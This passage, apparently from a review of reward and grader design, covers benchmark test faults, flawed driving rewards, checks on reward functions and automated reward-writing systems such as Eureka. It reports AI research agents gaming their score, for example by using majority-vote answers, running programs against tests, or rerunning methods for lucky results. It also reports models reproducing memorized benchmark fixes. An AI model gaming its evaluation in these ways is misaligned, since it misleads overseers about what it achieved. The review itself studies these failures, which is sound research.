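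Auditing failed problems also tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass those tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks, done with help from Anthropic's model Claude. The post lists lenient tests as the most common fault, but later gives that rank to task descriptions that require details no test checks. One task required a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but both its tests supplied an email address.

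OpenAI's engineers were also more likely than its agent-assisted review to notice lenient tests. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main fault for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents. Automated audits may therefore undercount the faults that a model in training could exploit.

Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3 percent. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, only 70 percent are sound, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

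Lenient tests can explain some of these passes, and memorization can explain others. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about that parameter from the project's release notes. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the model's score, while the best score on the benchmark had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months.

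### From benchmarks to training graders

A benchmark audit is only indirect evidence about the graders that companies use for training. Many training tasks come from open-source projects and their existing tests, as SWE-bench's tasks do, so they probably have similar faults. But companies select training tasks differently, and a fault can affect training differently than it affects a benchmark score.

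A test that rejects every solution lowers every model's score on a benchmark. In training with GRPO, it gives no learning signal, so it wastes compute but doesn't teach the model a bad habit. If 1 in 20 correct solutions instead passes because it happens to use the function name the test requires, training rewards guessing that name.

Lenient tests are more dangerous in training because they reward incomplete work. A buyer who discards tasks with a pass rate of zero removes the tests that no solution can pass but keeps the lenient ones. A training set could therefore have a higher share of lenient tests than the benchmark it resembles.

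The way a score combines test results affects how much one faulty test can distort it. Because SWE-bench gives credit only for passing every test, one faulty test out of 20 can turn a correct solution into a complete failure. If the score were the share of tests passed, the same solution would earn 0.95. But partial credit also creates an incentive to settle for a safe but incomplete program, so a designer would have to weigh the two effects.

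### Published rewards for self-driving cars

An audit of reward functions comes closer to the question of shape, because the formula itself is open to inspection. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving. They studied 10 of these in detail, usually by writing to the researchers for information missing from the publication. They also proposed eight checks that a designer can apply to any reward function:

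| Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| 1. Reward shaping | The reward includes hints about how to behave, with no guarantee that they are harmless |
| 2. Preference order | The reward ranks two outcomes in the opposite order from nearly everyone |
| 3. Indifference point | The reward favors taking risks that people would find unacceptable |
| 4. Loopholes | A trained agent earns more by doing something undesirable |
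| 5. Missing attributes | Something that people care about has no effect on the reward |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to make an agent perform better |
| 8. Incomplete description | A publication leaves out the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or the rules for ending an episode |

A failure on checks 1 to 4 means the reward has a flaw, while a failure on checks 5 to 8 is a warning. Checks 2 and 3 are the most useful for finding errors of shape, because they test how the points for different outcomes compare.

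At least 13 of the 19 publications used shaping, which means they gave the car hints by rewarding behavior such as staying near the center of the lane or steering straight. Such hints can backfire. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 publications in detail, and none of the eight separated the hints from the true reward. All eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error.

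To check preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays safely parked. They could calculate the total reward for both outcomes in nine of the ten publications, and in seven of those the crash earned more than staying parked. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where a crash matters less.

Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how this can happen. A car earns 1 point for each step of progress and loses 1 point for a crash. A car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes scores 3 points, while a parked car scores 0. The reward measures progress and crashes correctly but gives them the wrong relative weights.

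Raising the penalty to 10 lowers the score for the same crash to −6, but a car that crashes after 20 steps of progress still ends up with 10 points. To rule this out, the penalty has to exceed the most points a car could collect before crashing. A designer who tests only short drives could approve a reward that fails on long ones.

The slides also quote a reward that Wang and colleagues (2020) used to train a driving system. It subtracts 50 points for a collision and 50 for running out of time. A car that stays parked until the time limit therefore loses as much as one that crashes, and it also scores lower on the terms that reward speed and distance.

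### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still favor reckless driving. To find out, the designer calculates an indifference point, the chance of success at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked. A reward that Isele and colleagues (2018) used for crossing intersections gives 1 point for a successful crossing, subtracts 10 for a collision and charges 0.01 per step. Leaving out the small charge for time, the two options are equal when the chance of success, p, satisfies

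p − 10(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 10/11

Under this reward, a policy that crashes slightly less often than once in 11 crossings scores higher than one that never sets out. With the time penalty included, driving would outscore staying parked at even higher crash rates, because a parked car keeps losing points.

Knox and colleagues converted such figures into kilometers per collision and compared them with accident statistics. By their estimate, all nine rewards allowed more collisions per kilometer than a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 has, and even the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many. The estimate for drunk driving is rough, but even a tenfold error would not change the conclusion.

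One objection is that a realistic penalty could teach a policy early in training to stay parked, much as a penalty for wrong answers can teach a language model to decline every question. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually or starting from a policy that already drives fairly well.

Training software can also change the reward without the designer noticing. Knox warns about clipping, which limits rewards to a fixed range, and gives the example of a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1,000,000 for a collision. With these values, the average reward is positive only if fewer than about one trip in a million ends in a collision. If the software clips rewards to between −1 and 1, a collision gives −1, and the average stays positive until half of the trips end in a collision.

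*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. It also notes that the eight checks are hard to do by hand. Two outcomes are easy to compare on paper, but nobody can list every way a complex reward might encourage bad driving.

### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

The check on preference order compares only two outcomes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* extends it to many outcomes with a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a record of what an agent did in an episode. The method has four steps:

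1. Collect a varied set of trajectories, for example from partly trained agents.
2. Ask a person who knows the task to rank them.
3. Calculate the return of each trajectory under the proposed reward, and rank them by return.
4. Compare the two rankings pair by pair.

The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau, the measure that Booth and colleagues used to compare rankings of rewards:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

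Here P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete reversal.

The person can also rank gambles. Suppose a driving reward gives a total of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. This order is right, so the coefficient is 1. Now add a gamble with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a crash. Its average return is 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings now agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient falls to (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

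The coefficient counts every pair equally, however serious the disagreement. In this example, the single wrong pair means the reward favors a trip with a one-in-ten chance of a crash. A designer should therefore look at which pairs disagree as well as at the coefficient.

The measure does not require a correct reward for comparison, and changes that don't matter, such as doubling every reward, do not affect it. Potential-based shaping bonuses do not affect it either, as long as the episodes don't end and the trajectories being compared have the same distribution of starting states.

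*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose the better of two reward functions at a time for Hungry Thirsty. Booth and colleagues' participants had written many of these functions. The practitioners all saw a ranking of 12 trajectories that supposedly came from an expert. Besides the ranking, they saw only the reward functions in one condition, the functions and their coefficients in another, and the functions, their coefficients and a plot of the two rankings in a third.

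| Information about each reward | Share of choices that led to better agents | Mental workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula only | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| Formula and coefficient | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| Formula, coefficient and plot | 0.95 | 1.83 |

The improvement is large, though 11 people is a small sample. The conditions also favored the coefficient. The researchers generated the expert's ranking from the task metric, so it contained none of the mistakes a real expert might make. Participants chose between finished rewards instead of writing their own, and the reported time savings do not account for the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories. Three participants made no mistakes even without the coefficient.

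*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the approach to people who adjust a reward themselves, in a study using a simulated moon landing. It also uses the coefficient as a training objective for reward models.

The coefficient depends heavily on the set of trajectories used to compute it. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients from 12 well-chosen trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. But if all the trajectories come from one part of the task, the coefficient can miss a problem elsewhere.

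### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If a designer has a trusted reward, a program can compare another reward with it without human rankings. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance for this purpose called EPIC. It needs no training runs, and its two steps remove differences between the rewards that cannot affect the optimal policy.

The first step removes shaping bonuses. It replaces the reward r for a move from state s to state s′ by action a with

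r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

where A, S and S′ are an action and two states drawn at random, and E is the average over such draws. If someone has added a potential-based bonus, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the second term in the formula contributes −γΦ(s′) and the third contributes Φ(s), which cancels the bonus. The remaining terms contain only averages of Φ, and they cancel too.

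The second step calculates ρ, the correlation between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 if the rewards differ only in scale, an added constant and shaping, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that rewards with different formulas can therefore have a distance of 0.

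*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves that its measure of distance between two reward functions limits how much true return an agent can lose by following the wrong one. In its experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well agents trained on the learned reward would do, even in environments not used to learn that reward.

The main limitation is that the comparison requires a trusted reward, and a designer who already has one can usually train on it directly. The distance is more useful for checking whether a faster or learned version still matches the original, or whether two candidate rewards really differ.

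A second problem arises when EPIC compares learned rewards. It draws states at random, so it may evaluate moves that could never happen, such as a car jumping across town in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can give meaningless values for moves unlike those in its training data, and proposes a distance that accounts for how the environment works.

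### Solving small cases exactly

In a small enough task, a designer can compute the optimal policy for the proposed reward and judge that policy by the task metric, as Booth and colleagues did in Hungry Thirsty.

The result applies only to the cases the designer solves. Some rewards in that study failed only in the layout with the longest distances. A small version of a task should therefore keep the features that could make the reward fail, such as long distances or scarce resources.

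Checking a simple reward may not require a computer. Knox recommends designing rewards whose total has a plain meaning. If an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, its return is minus the number of steps it took. If it instead earns 1 point for every step towards the goal, its return is the number of those steps, so it is easy to see that the agent has an incentive to go back and forth, as in Klassen's bicycle example.

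### Scoring deliberately bad solutions

A designer can also submit known bad behavior and see what score it gets. For example, the drive that ends in a crash exposed a flaw in seven of nine published rewards. For a programming task, the designer can take a correct solution, remove one required feature and run the tests. If the tests still pass, they do not check that feature. In the registration task from SWE-bench Pro, a program that still required an email address could have passed.

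It is just as important to submit good solutions that differ from the designer's own. Renaming "get_annotation" in a correct program would have revealed the overly strict test in SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes another task, from a project with a bug that made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The benchmark kept the tests from before the fix, so a correct program fails them and a program with the bug passes.

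This post and OpenAI's audits show that the gaps exist but not how often a policy would find them, because neither involved training a model on the faulty tests. The method also depends on the designer thinking of bad cases. In driving, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that programs that search for dangerous traffic situations could supply some of these cases automatically.

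### Testing on held-out tasks

The remaining method is to train an agent and test it on tasks that the designer did not use to develop the reward. This can catch rewards that work only on the designer's own examples. Performance on those tasks must be measured with the task metric, not the training reward.

Held-out tasks lose their value once a model has seen them. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about problems in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Public tasks based on public code are especially likely to end up in training data, and OpenAI now recommends investing in privately written ones.

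FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, but OpenAI had commissioned 300 of them and had access to most of the solutions. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, Epoch AI planned to withhold 50 randomly chosen solutions for testing. Random selection matters because a set of unusually easy or hard problems would not be comparable with the rest.

### Checking the dose example

The drug example shows which of these methods can find an error of shape. The right dose is 10 units, and the true value of a dose x is −(x − 10)². The table shows the results of three checks on whole-number doses, first up to 10 and then up to 20. Because the dose is chosen once, EPIC's first step only subtracts the average score, so the distance depends on the correlation between the evaluator's scores and the true values.

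| Check | Doses included | Evaluator that pays x | Pass mark at 10 | Minus the distance from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking coefficient (1 is best) | 0 to 10 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Ranking coefficient (1 is best) | 0 to 20 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| EPIC distance (0 is best) | 0 to 10 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| EPIC distance (0 is best) | 0 to 20 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Highest-scoring dose | 0 to 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
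| Highest-scoring dose | 0 to 20 | 20 | Any from 10 to 20 | 10 |

The evaluator that gives a score of x passes every check on doses up to 10. In that range, its score differs from minus the distance from 10 only by a constant, so no check limited to those doses can distinguish the two evaluators. Across the full range, it fails all three checks, and its ranking coefficient drops to 0 because it ranks the doses above 10 in reverse order.

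The pass mark looks worse than the linear reward on doses up to 10, because it gives every dose below 10 the same score. A designer who checked only that range might choose the linear reward, which leads to a dose of 20. The full range shows that the pass mark also has a serious flaw, since doses above 10 tie with 10 for the top score. A program that tries doses in increasing order and reports the first one with the top score would return 10 and hide this flaw, so the designer should have it report every dose with that score.

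The evaluator that uses minus the distance has the wrong curvature. Ranking sure doses cannot reveal this, but adding gambles to the ranking can. For example, the evaluator gets the choice between a sure dose of 14 and a coin toss between 10 and 17 wrong. The EPIC distance of 0.13 shows a difference but not whether it is harmful. The linear reward has almost the same EPIC distance on doses up to 10, and it leads to disaster once larger doses are possible.

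Submitting a deliberately bad dose of 20 exposes both of the more harmful evaluators. The linear reward gives it 20 points, compared with 10 for the right dose, and the pass mark gives both doses 1 point. A bad dose of 0 exposes neither evaluator, since both score it below the right dose. A designer who tests only for underdosing will therefore miss the problem.

Held-out tests have the same weakness. Suppose the clinic stocks only 10 units per patient during training. An agent trained on the linear reward gives every patient 10 units, and it will do the same for new patients under that limit. The flaw appears only if the held-out cases allow a larger dose.

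The methods also differ in how much the designer needs to know. The EPIC distance requires the true value of every dose, while the ranking requires only someone who can say which of two doses is better. Submitting an overdose requires knowing only one bad case, so it is a sensible first check when the right curve is unknown, as long as the designer tries extremes in both directions.

### What a study should report

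Readers can apply these checks to published work only if it contains enough detail. Knox and colleagues studied 10 publications closely, and only 1 fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode. They recommend that researchers publish all of these and explain why they chose them. If a car can end an episode by crashing, for example, a reader who doesn't know the rules for ending episodes can't calculate whether crashing gives a higher return than continuing to drive.

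They also recommend defining the true reward separately from any shaping reward and reporting both totals. If the total with shaping rises during training while the true total stays flat or falls, the agent is probably collecting shaping rewards instead of doing the task, which would look like success if only the combined total were reported.

Shaping rewards that change during training need a fuller description. Bahrpeyma's 2026 framework compares 12 families of such methods by how the reward changes over time, what information drives the change and what theoretical guarantee applies. It also separates methods that add a bonus to the task reward from those that replace it. Readers can judge whether the proof of policy invariance covers a study's method if the study reports these details.

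Bahrpeyma identifies stored experience and reward normalization among the software details that can undermine a guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved. A study that claims this guarantee should therefore report whether it recalculates stored bonuses when the potential changes, and whether it clips or rescales rewards before the agent learns from them.

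## Trials of automated evaluator design

Researchers have begun to hand parts of evaluator design to language models. Some have also experimented with having language models do nearly all of the research while people keep control of the evaluator.

### Research agents with a fixed score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, describes nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 that worked as researchers on one problem. A weak language model had to teach a stronger one, and the agents looked for training methods that would make the stronger model much better than its teacher. A method's score was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

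score = (trained model − weak teacher) / (best possible result − weak teacher)

If the teacher answers 60 percent of questions correctly and the strong model could reach 80 percent, a method that gets it to 75 percent scores 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. The agents proposed their own methods, ran experiments, shared findings and sent each idea to a server for scoring. After five more days, or 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

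These scores come from chat tasks. The researchers then tried the two best methods on mathematics and coding. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and even the coding score was about twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. The best method gave no statistically significant improvement when the researchers used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production system. Anthropic cautions that this trial tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method. It also notes that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, much as a hand-tuned reward can overfit one algorithm.

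Some agents also gamed the score. On mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a coding task where the model was supposed to predict whether a program was correct, an agent found it could run the program against some tests and read off the result. The researchers disqualified these entries, which they could do only because they inspected the methods as well as the scores.

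Anthropic suggests that evaluation could become the main bottleneck in this kind of research. If agents can test ideas easily, they may make up for poor judgment about which ideas are promising by trying many of them. The bottleneck is then setting up experiments whose results people can trust. The study fits this argument, since the agents nearly reached the maximum score within days and the remaining questions were about what the score meant. But the failure at production scale could also mean that the agents had not found a good enough idea. Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with one objective measure of success, and it says that most alignment problems are less tidy.

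In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The researchers chose three to five benchmarks for each problem and checked samples from each by hand. For every benchmark, they measured the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers.

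The choice between an ordinary average and a geometric mean can change which method ranks higher. Suppose one method closes 90, 90 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks, and another closes 50 percent on each. The first method scores higher on an ordinary average, 0.63 to 0.50, but lower on the geometric mean, 0.43 to 0.50. The geometric mean is also zero for any method that closes none of the gap on even one benchmark.

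For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result did not generalize. The same kind of search was therefore much more useful when the evaluator had better coverage.

The rule for protecting general ability was less helpful because it was pass-or-fail. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval on a capability test fell entirely below the original model's. With their sample sizes, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 percentage points to fail. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and every one passed. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but ten out of ten are hard to explain that way. The rule did not penalize a 9-point loss,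 so it did not steer the search away from one. A penalty that grew with the loss would have steered the search toward smaller losses.

A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its problem. Chen and colleagues see a more basic limit in problems without a benchmark, because they give agents nothing to improve. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

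### How a language model writes a reward

The main approach to automating the evaluator itself comes from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*. Their system works in a loop:

1. The language model GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code without its reward function, then writes 16 reward functions as short programs.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each reward.
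3. A task metric, such as the share of successful attempts, ranks the trained policies.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward, along with a summary of how each of its components and the task metric changed during training.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 revised rewards, and the loop repeats.

Each run has five rounds, and Ma and colleagues did five runs per task, trying up to 400 rewards for each task. They tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 types of robot and compared its rewards with those supplied with the benchmarks, which the tasks' designers had written. They report that Eureka beat the human rewards on 83 percent of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52 percent.

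The 83 percent seems to include ties. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or exceeded the human level on all 9 tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other, and 24 out of 29 is 83 percent. The comparison used training settings tuned for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. Eureka also had an advantage, because it used the task metric to choose among many rewards for each task.

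Eureka can change the functional form of a reward as well as its weights. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a robot hand turns an object. The first draft of the reward added the distance d between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the hand earned more by staying away from the object. The revision used the same distance but corrected the shape of the term by replacing d with e^(−10d), which falls from 1 at a distance of zero to 0.37 at a distance of 0.1.

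The revised reward contains another odd curve. It subtracts 0.2e^(−5(v − 0.5)) when the object's rotation speed v is above 0.5, and nothing at lower speeds. The penalty is about 0.2 just above the threshold but only 0.016 at a speed of 1, so it shrinks as the object spins faster. The loop keeps whichever reward produces the best result on the task metric, without checking whether each term's curve makes sense, so an odd term stays if it does no visible harm to that result.

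When Ma and colleagues gave Eureka a human-written reward as its first draft, the resulting reward was better than both the human one and the one Eureka wrote from scratch on every task they tried. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. If so, errors of shape should be common in hand-written rewards. The evidence is indirect, because Eureka could also add terms and change weights.

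A comparison with an older system, L2R, supports the same conclusion. In L2R, a language model sets the parameters of ready-made reward components, and Ma and colleagues gave it components from the human rewards where they could. L2R performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks but much worse on complicated ones, even when both systems had tried the same number of rewards. Being able to write new formulas probably helped Eureka, although the two systems also prompt the language model differently.

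### Searching more widely

Eureka builds each round on the best reward from the previous one, so it can abandon a reward that needed only one more change. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep every reward in a tree, where each branch is a revision of an earlier reward. The system decides which branch to extend by comparing

value + λ(√(2 ln(N + 1)/n) + s)

The value reflects the best task results found on that branch. N is the number of visits to the parent, n is the number of visits to the branch, and s is the language model's estimate of how promising the reward is. If the parent has had 20 visits, the square root is about 2.5 for a branch with one visit and 0.8 for a branch with ten, so less-visited branches get a larger bonus. The weight λ shrinks during the search, which shifts the emphasis from exploring new branches to improving good ones.

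The system gives the language model separate instructions for changing a reward's structure, such as adding a component, and for adjusting the reward's weights. Other instructions are for combining parts of successful rewards, learning from the history of a branch, or trying something deliberately different.

The table shows results on seven tasks with the language model GPT-4o, when each automated method could try 80 rewards. The first column of results comes from training directly on the task metric. Higher numbers are better, and each task has its own scale.

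| Task | Task metric as reward | Human reward | Eureka | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.14 | 6.75 | 5.77 | 7.10 |
| Anymal | −2.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Humanoid | 3.01 | 5.89 | 5.44 | 6.37 |
| Quadcopter | −1.35 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| AllegroHand | 0.03 | 11.41 | 22.55 | 24.04 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| ShadowHand | 0.04 | 8.56 | 12.27 | 14.09 |

Gao and colleagues also convert each result to a scale on which training with the task metric as reward scores 0 and training with the human reward scores 1. On average, RF-Agent scores 2.68 on this scale and Eureka 2.00. Much of that difference comes from FrankaCabinet, a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. There the human reward is only 0.07 better than the task metric, so RF-Agent's improvement of 0.75 becomes a score of 10.7. Without this task, the averages are about 1.34 and 1.19. The summary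 measure is flawed because it averages unbounded ratios, which lets one task outweigh the other six.

The search also takes a lot of compute, since every candidate reward requires a full training run. On ten harder tasks with two robot hands, each method could try 512 rewards per task. RF-Agent's rewards matched or slightly beat the human-designed ones where those already worked well, and did clearly better on most of the other tasks.

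Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, make good components easier to reuse by requiring every reward to be a weighted sum of modules, each a short program for one aspect of the task. The language model can rewrite a module's code. The weights depend partly on the model's judgment and partly on how closely each module's reward rose and fell with task performance during training. If a round of changes makes the results much worse, the system returns to the earlier modules. Liu and colleagues report that the system outperformed other automated methods by 25.2 percent on locomotion tasks and 6.6 percent on manipulation tasks.

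### Judging the behavior as well as the result

These systems rank rewards by a task metric, so they can't distinguish two policies that get the same result in different ways. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the behavior itself. GPT-5 divides an instruction into subtasks, writes several rewards and examines videos of the policies trained on them. It scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and describes what went wrong. The next round starts from the reward with the highest average score.

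Lee and colleagues tested the system on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 tasks for a humanoid robot. They measured success with each benchmark's own check and had a different model, GPT-4.1, rate how well videos of the behavior matched the instruction.

| Reward | Tabletop: success | Tabletop: follows instruction | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
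| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | Slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Detailed human reward | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

In one humanoid task, the robot was supposed to stand behind a package, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka's reward produced a policy that threw the package. An early reward from Reward Design Agent also led to full success by the wrong method. The robot leaned on the package with its torso and was rated only 0.30 for following the instruction.

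The next version multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact reading of whichever hand had less contact. If one hand is off the package, the robot gets no reward for moving it, whereas a sum would still have rewarded the movement. The reward already measured contact for both hands, so this version changed how it combined those readings. Over several rounds of such revisions, the rating rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human reward.

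In a separate test on two tasks, Lee and colleagues added the video analysis to a version of Eureka. The rating for following instructions rose from 0.35 to 0.82, and success rose from 0.55 to 0.83. The gain in success is reassuring because it does not depend on a language model's judgment. The ratings are weaker evidence, since GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 come from the same company and may overlook the same faults.

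In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) also used human evaluators. They observe that people can often recognize a style of movement more easily than they can describe it in a formula. A four-legged robot told to trot may pull itself along with its front legs, dragging its hind legs, and still earn a high reward for speed. In the *ROOT* system, Gemini 3.1 Pro comments on videos of each policy, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet uses the comments to revise the reward. Across seven tasks, a video model rated the new policies 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.56 for the baseline. Human evaluators preferred the new policies in 51 to 63 percent of comparisons, nearly an even split at the low end.

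### When generated rewards fail

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied why rewards written by a language model often don't work. Most of their tasks take place in small grid worlds where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door or reach a goal. They identified three kinds of failure:

- Reward flooding: small payments at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One generated reward paid 0.02 points for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5 percent of the time. If finishing paid 1 point, 50 steps forward would earn as much.
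- Misunderstanding the environment: the reward uses the wrong number for an action or refers to information that doesn't exist.
- Weak shaping: the bonuses are too small to guide the agent. This was rarer and harder to identify.

Reward flooding comes from the way rewards accumulate, as in the bicycle experiment. Misunderstanding the environment produces a reward that measures the wrong thing, and this error disappeared when the prompt described the environment completely.

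Wang and colleagues tried to repair failures with short test runs of 500 episodes. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20 percent of the time, the system warns the language model that its reward function may reward something other than the task. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10 percent, the warning is that the bonuses may be too weak. The model then revises the reward function, up to three times. The table gives success rates in percent.

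| Task | No added reward | Single draft | With repairs | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

The repairs helped a great deal on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent did best without any added reward.

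Much of the improvement may come from better instructions rather than from diagnosing each failure. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the numerical results and asked for a better reward, success fell to 68.6 percent on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5 percent on KeyCorridor. With a fixed list of common mistakes but no specific diagnosis, success reached 87.6 and 70.7 percent. They then gave the single-draft method the same full instructions as the repair method and tested both methods on two tasks with three language models. None of the six differences between the methods remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

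The diagnosis could also be wrong. In a smaller test with three runs per condition, removing the warning about high reward and low success raised the KeyCorridor result from 71 to 100 percent. The warning had probably led the language model to change rewards that were already working.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much the choice of reward affects success. On DoorKey-8×8, they generated several rewards from the same prompt and trained several agents on each. The choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96 percent of the variation in success, with a plausible range of 66 to 100 percent, and chance differences in training accounted for very little. In a continuous movement task, the reward mattered less and chance mattered more.

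### Changes of form and changes of weight

All six systems described above can change the curve of an individual term. They differ more in how freely they can combine terms and in what they use to judge the result.

| System | Form of a term | Weights | How terms combine | What guides the choice of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Yes | Yes | Any program | Task metric |
| RF-Agent | Yes | Yes, with a separate instruction | Any program | Task metric and the model's own estimate |
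| MLREF | Yes, inside a module | Yes | Always a weighted sum of modules | Task metric |
| Reward Design Agent | Yes | Yes | Starts as a weighted sum, can add conditions | Subtask scores from video |
| ROOT | Yes | Yes | Any program | Descriptions of video |
| Diagnostic repair | Yes | Yes | Any program | Success rate and warnings |

MLREF could still make one term depend on another, as in the package example, but only by putting both in the same module.

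The main comparisons show that automated redesign can improve a reward, but not how much of the improvement comes from the reward's shape. Gao and colleagues came closest to separating the effects when they removed RF-Agent's special instructions one at a time. Removing either the structural changes or the weight changes made the results worse. But the structural changes include adding and deleting components, which changes what the reward measures. A researcher could isolate the effect of shape by fixing the list of measured quantities and comparing two searches with the same number of training runs each, one that changes only the weights and one that also changes the curves.

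### Generated tests and graders

Automating the design of language-model graders raises a similar problem, because a program that writes both a solution and its tests may miss the same requirements in both. In the rubric experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, language models wrote the criteria, but people chose the weights.

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) studied generated tests in Jitskit, a system that writes a key-value store for a particular workload. A key-value store is database software that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. One agent plans a design, another writes the code, and the system checks that the program is correct and measures its speed. The feedback guides the next version of the program but does not change the language model's parameters.

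In early trials, the agents received only one overall figure, such as the number of requests handled per second. They made the obvious improvements in 8 to 12 rounds, then stalled and tried changes more or less at random. They could see from the figure whether a change had helped, but not why. The researchers added measurements such as how often the program found data in fast memory and how long its processes waited for each other. The useful measurements depended on the workload, so whoever designed the evaluator had to consider both together.

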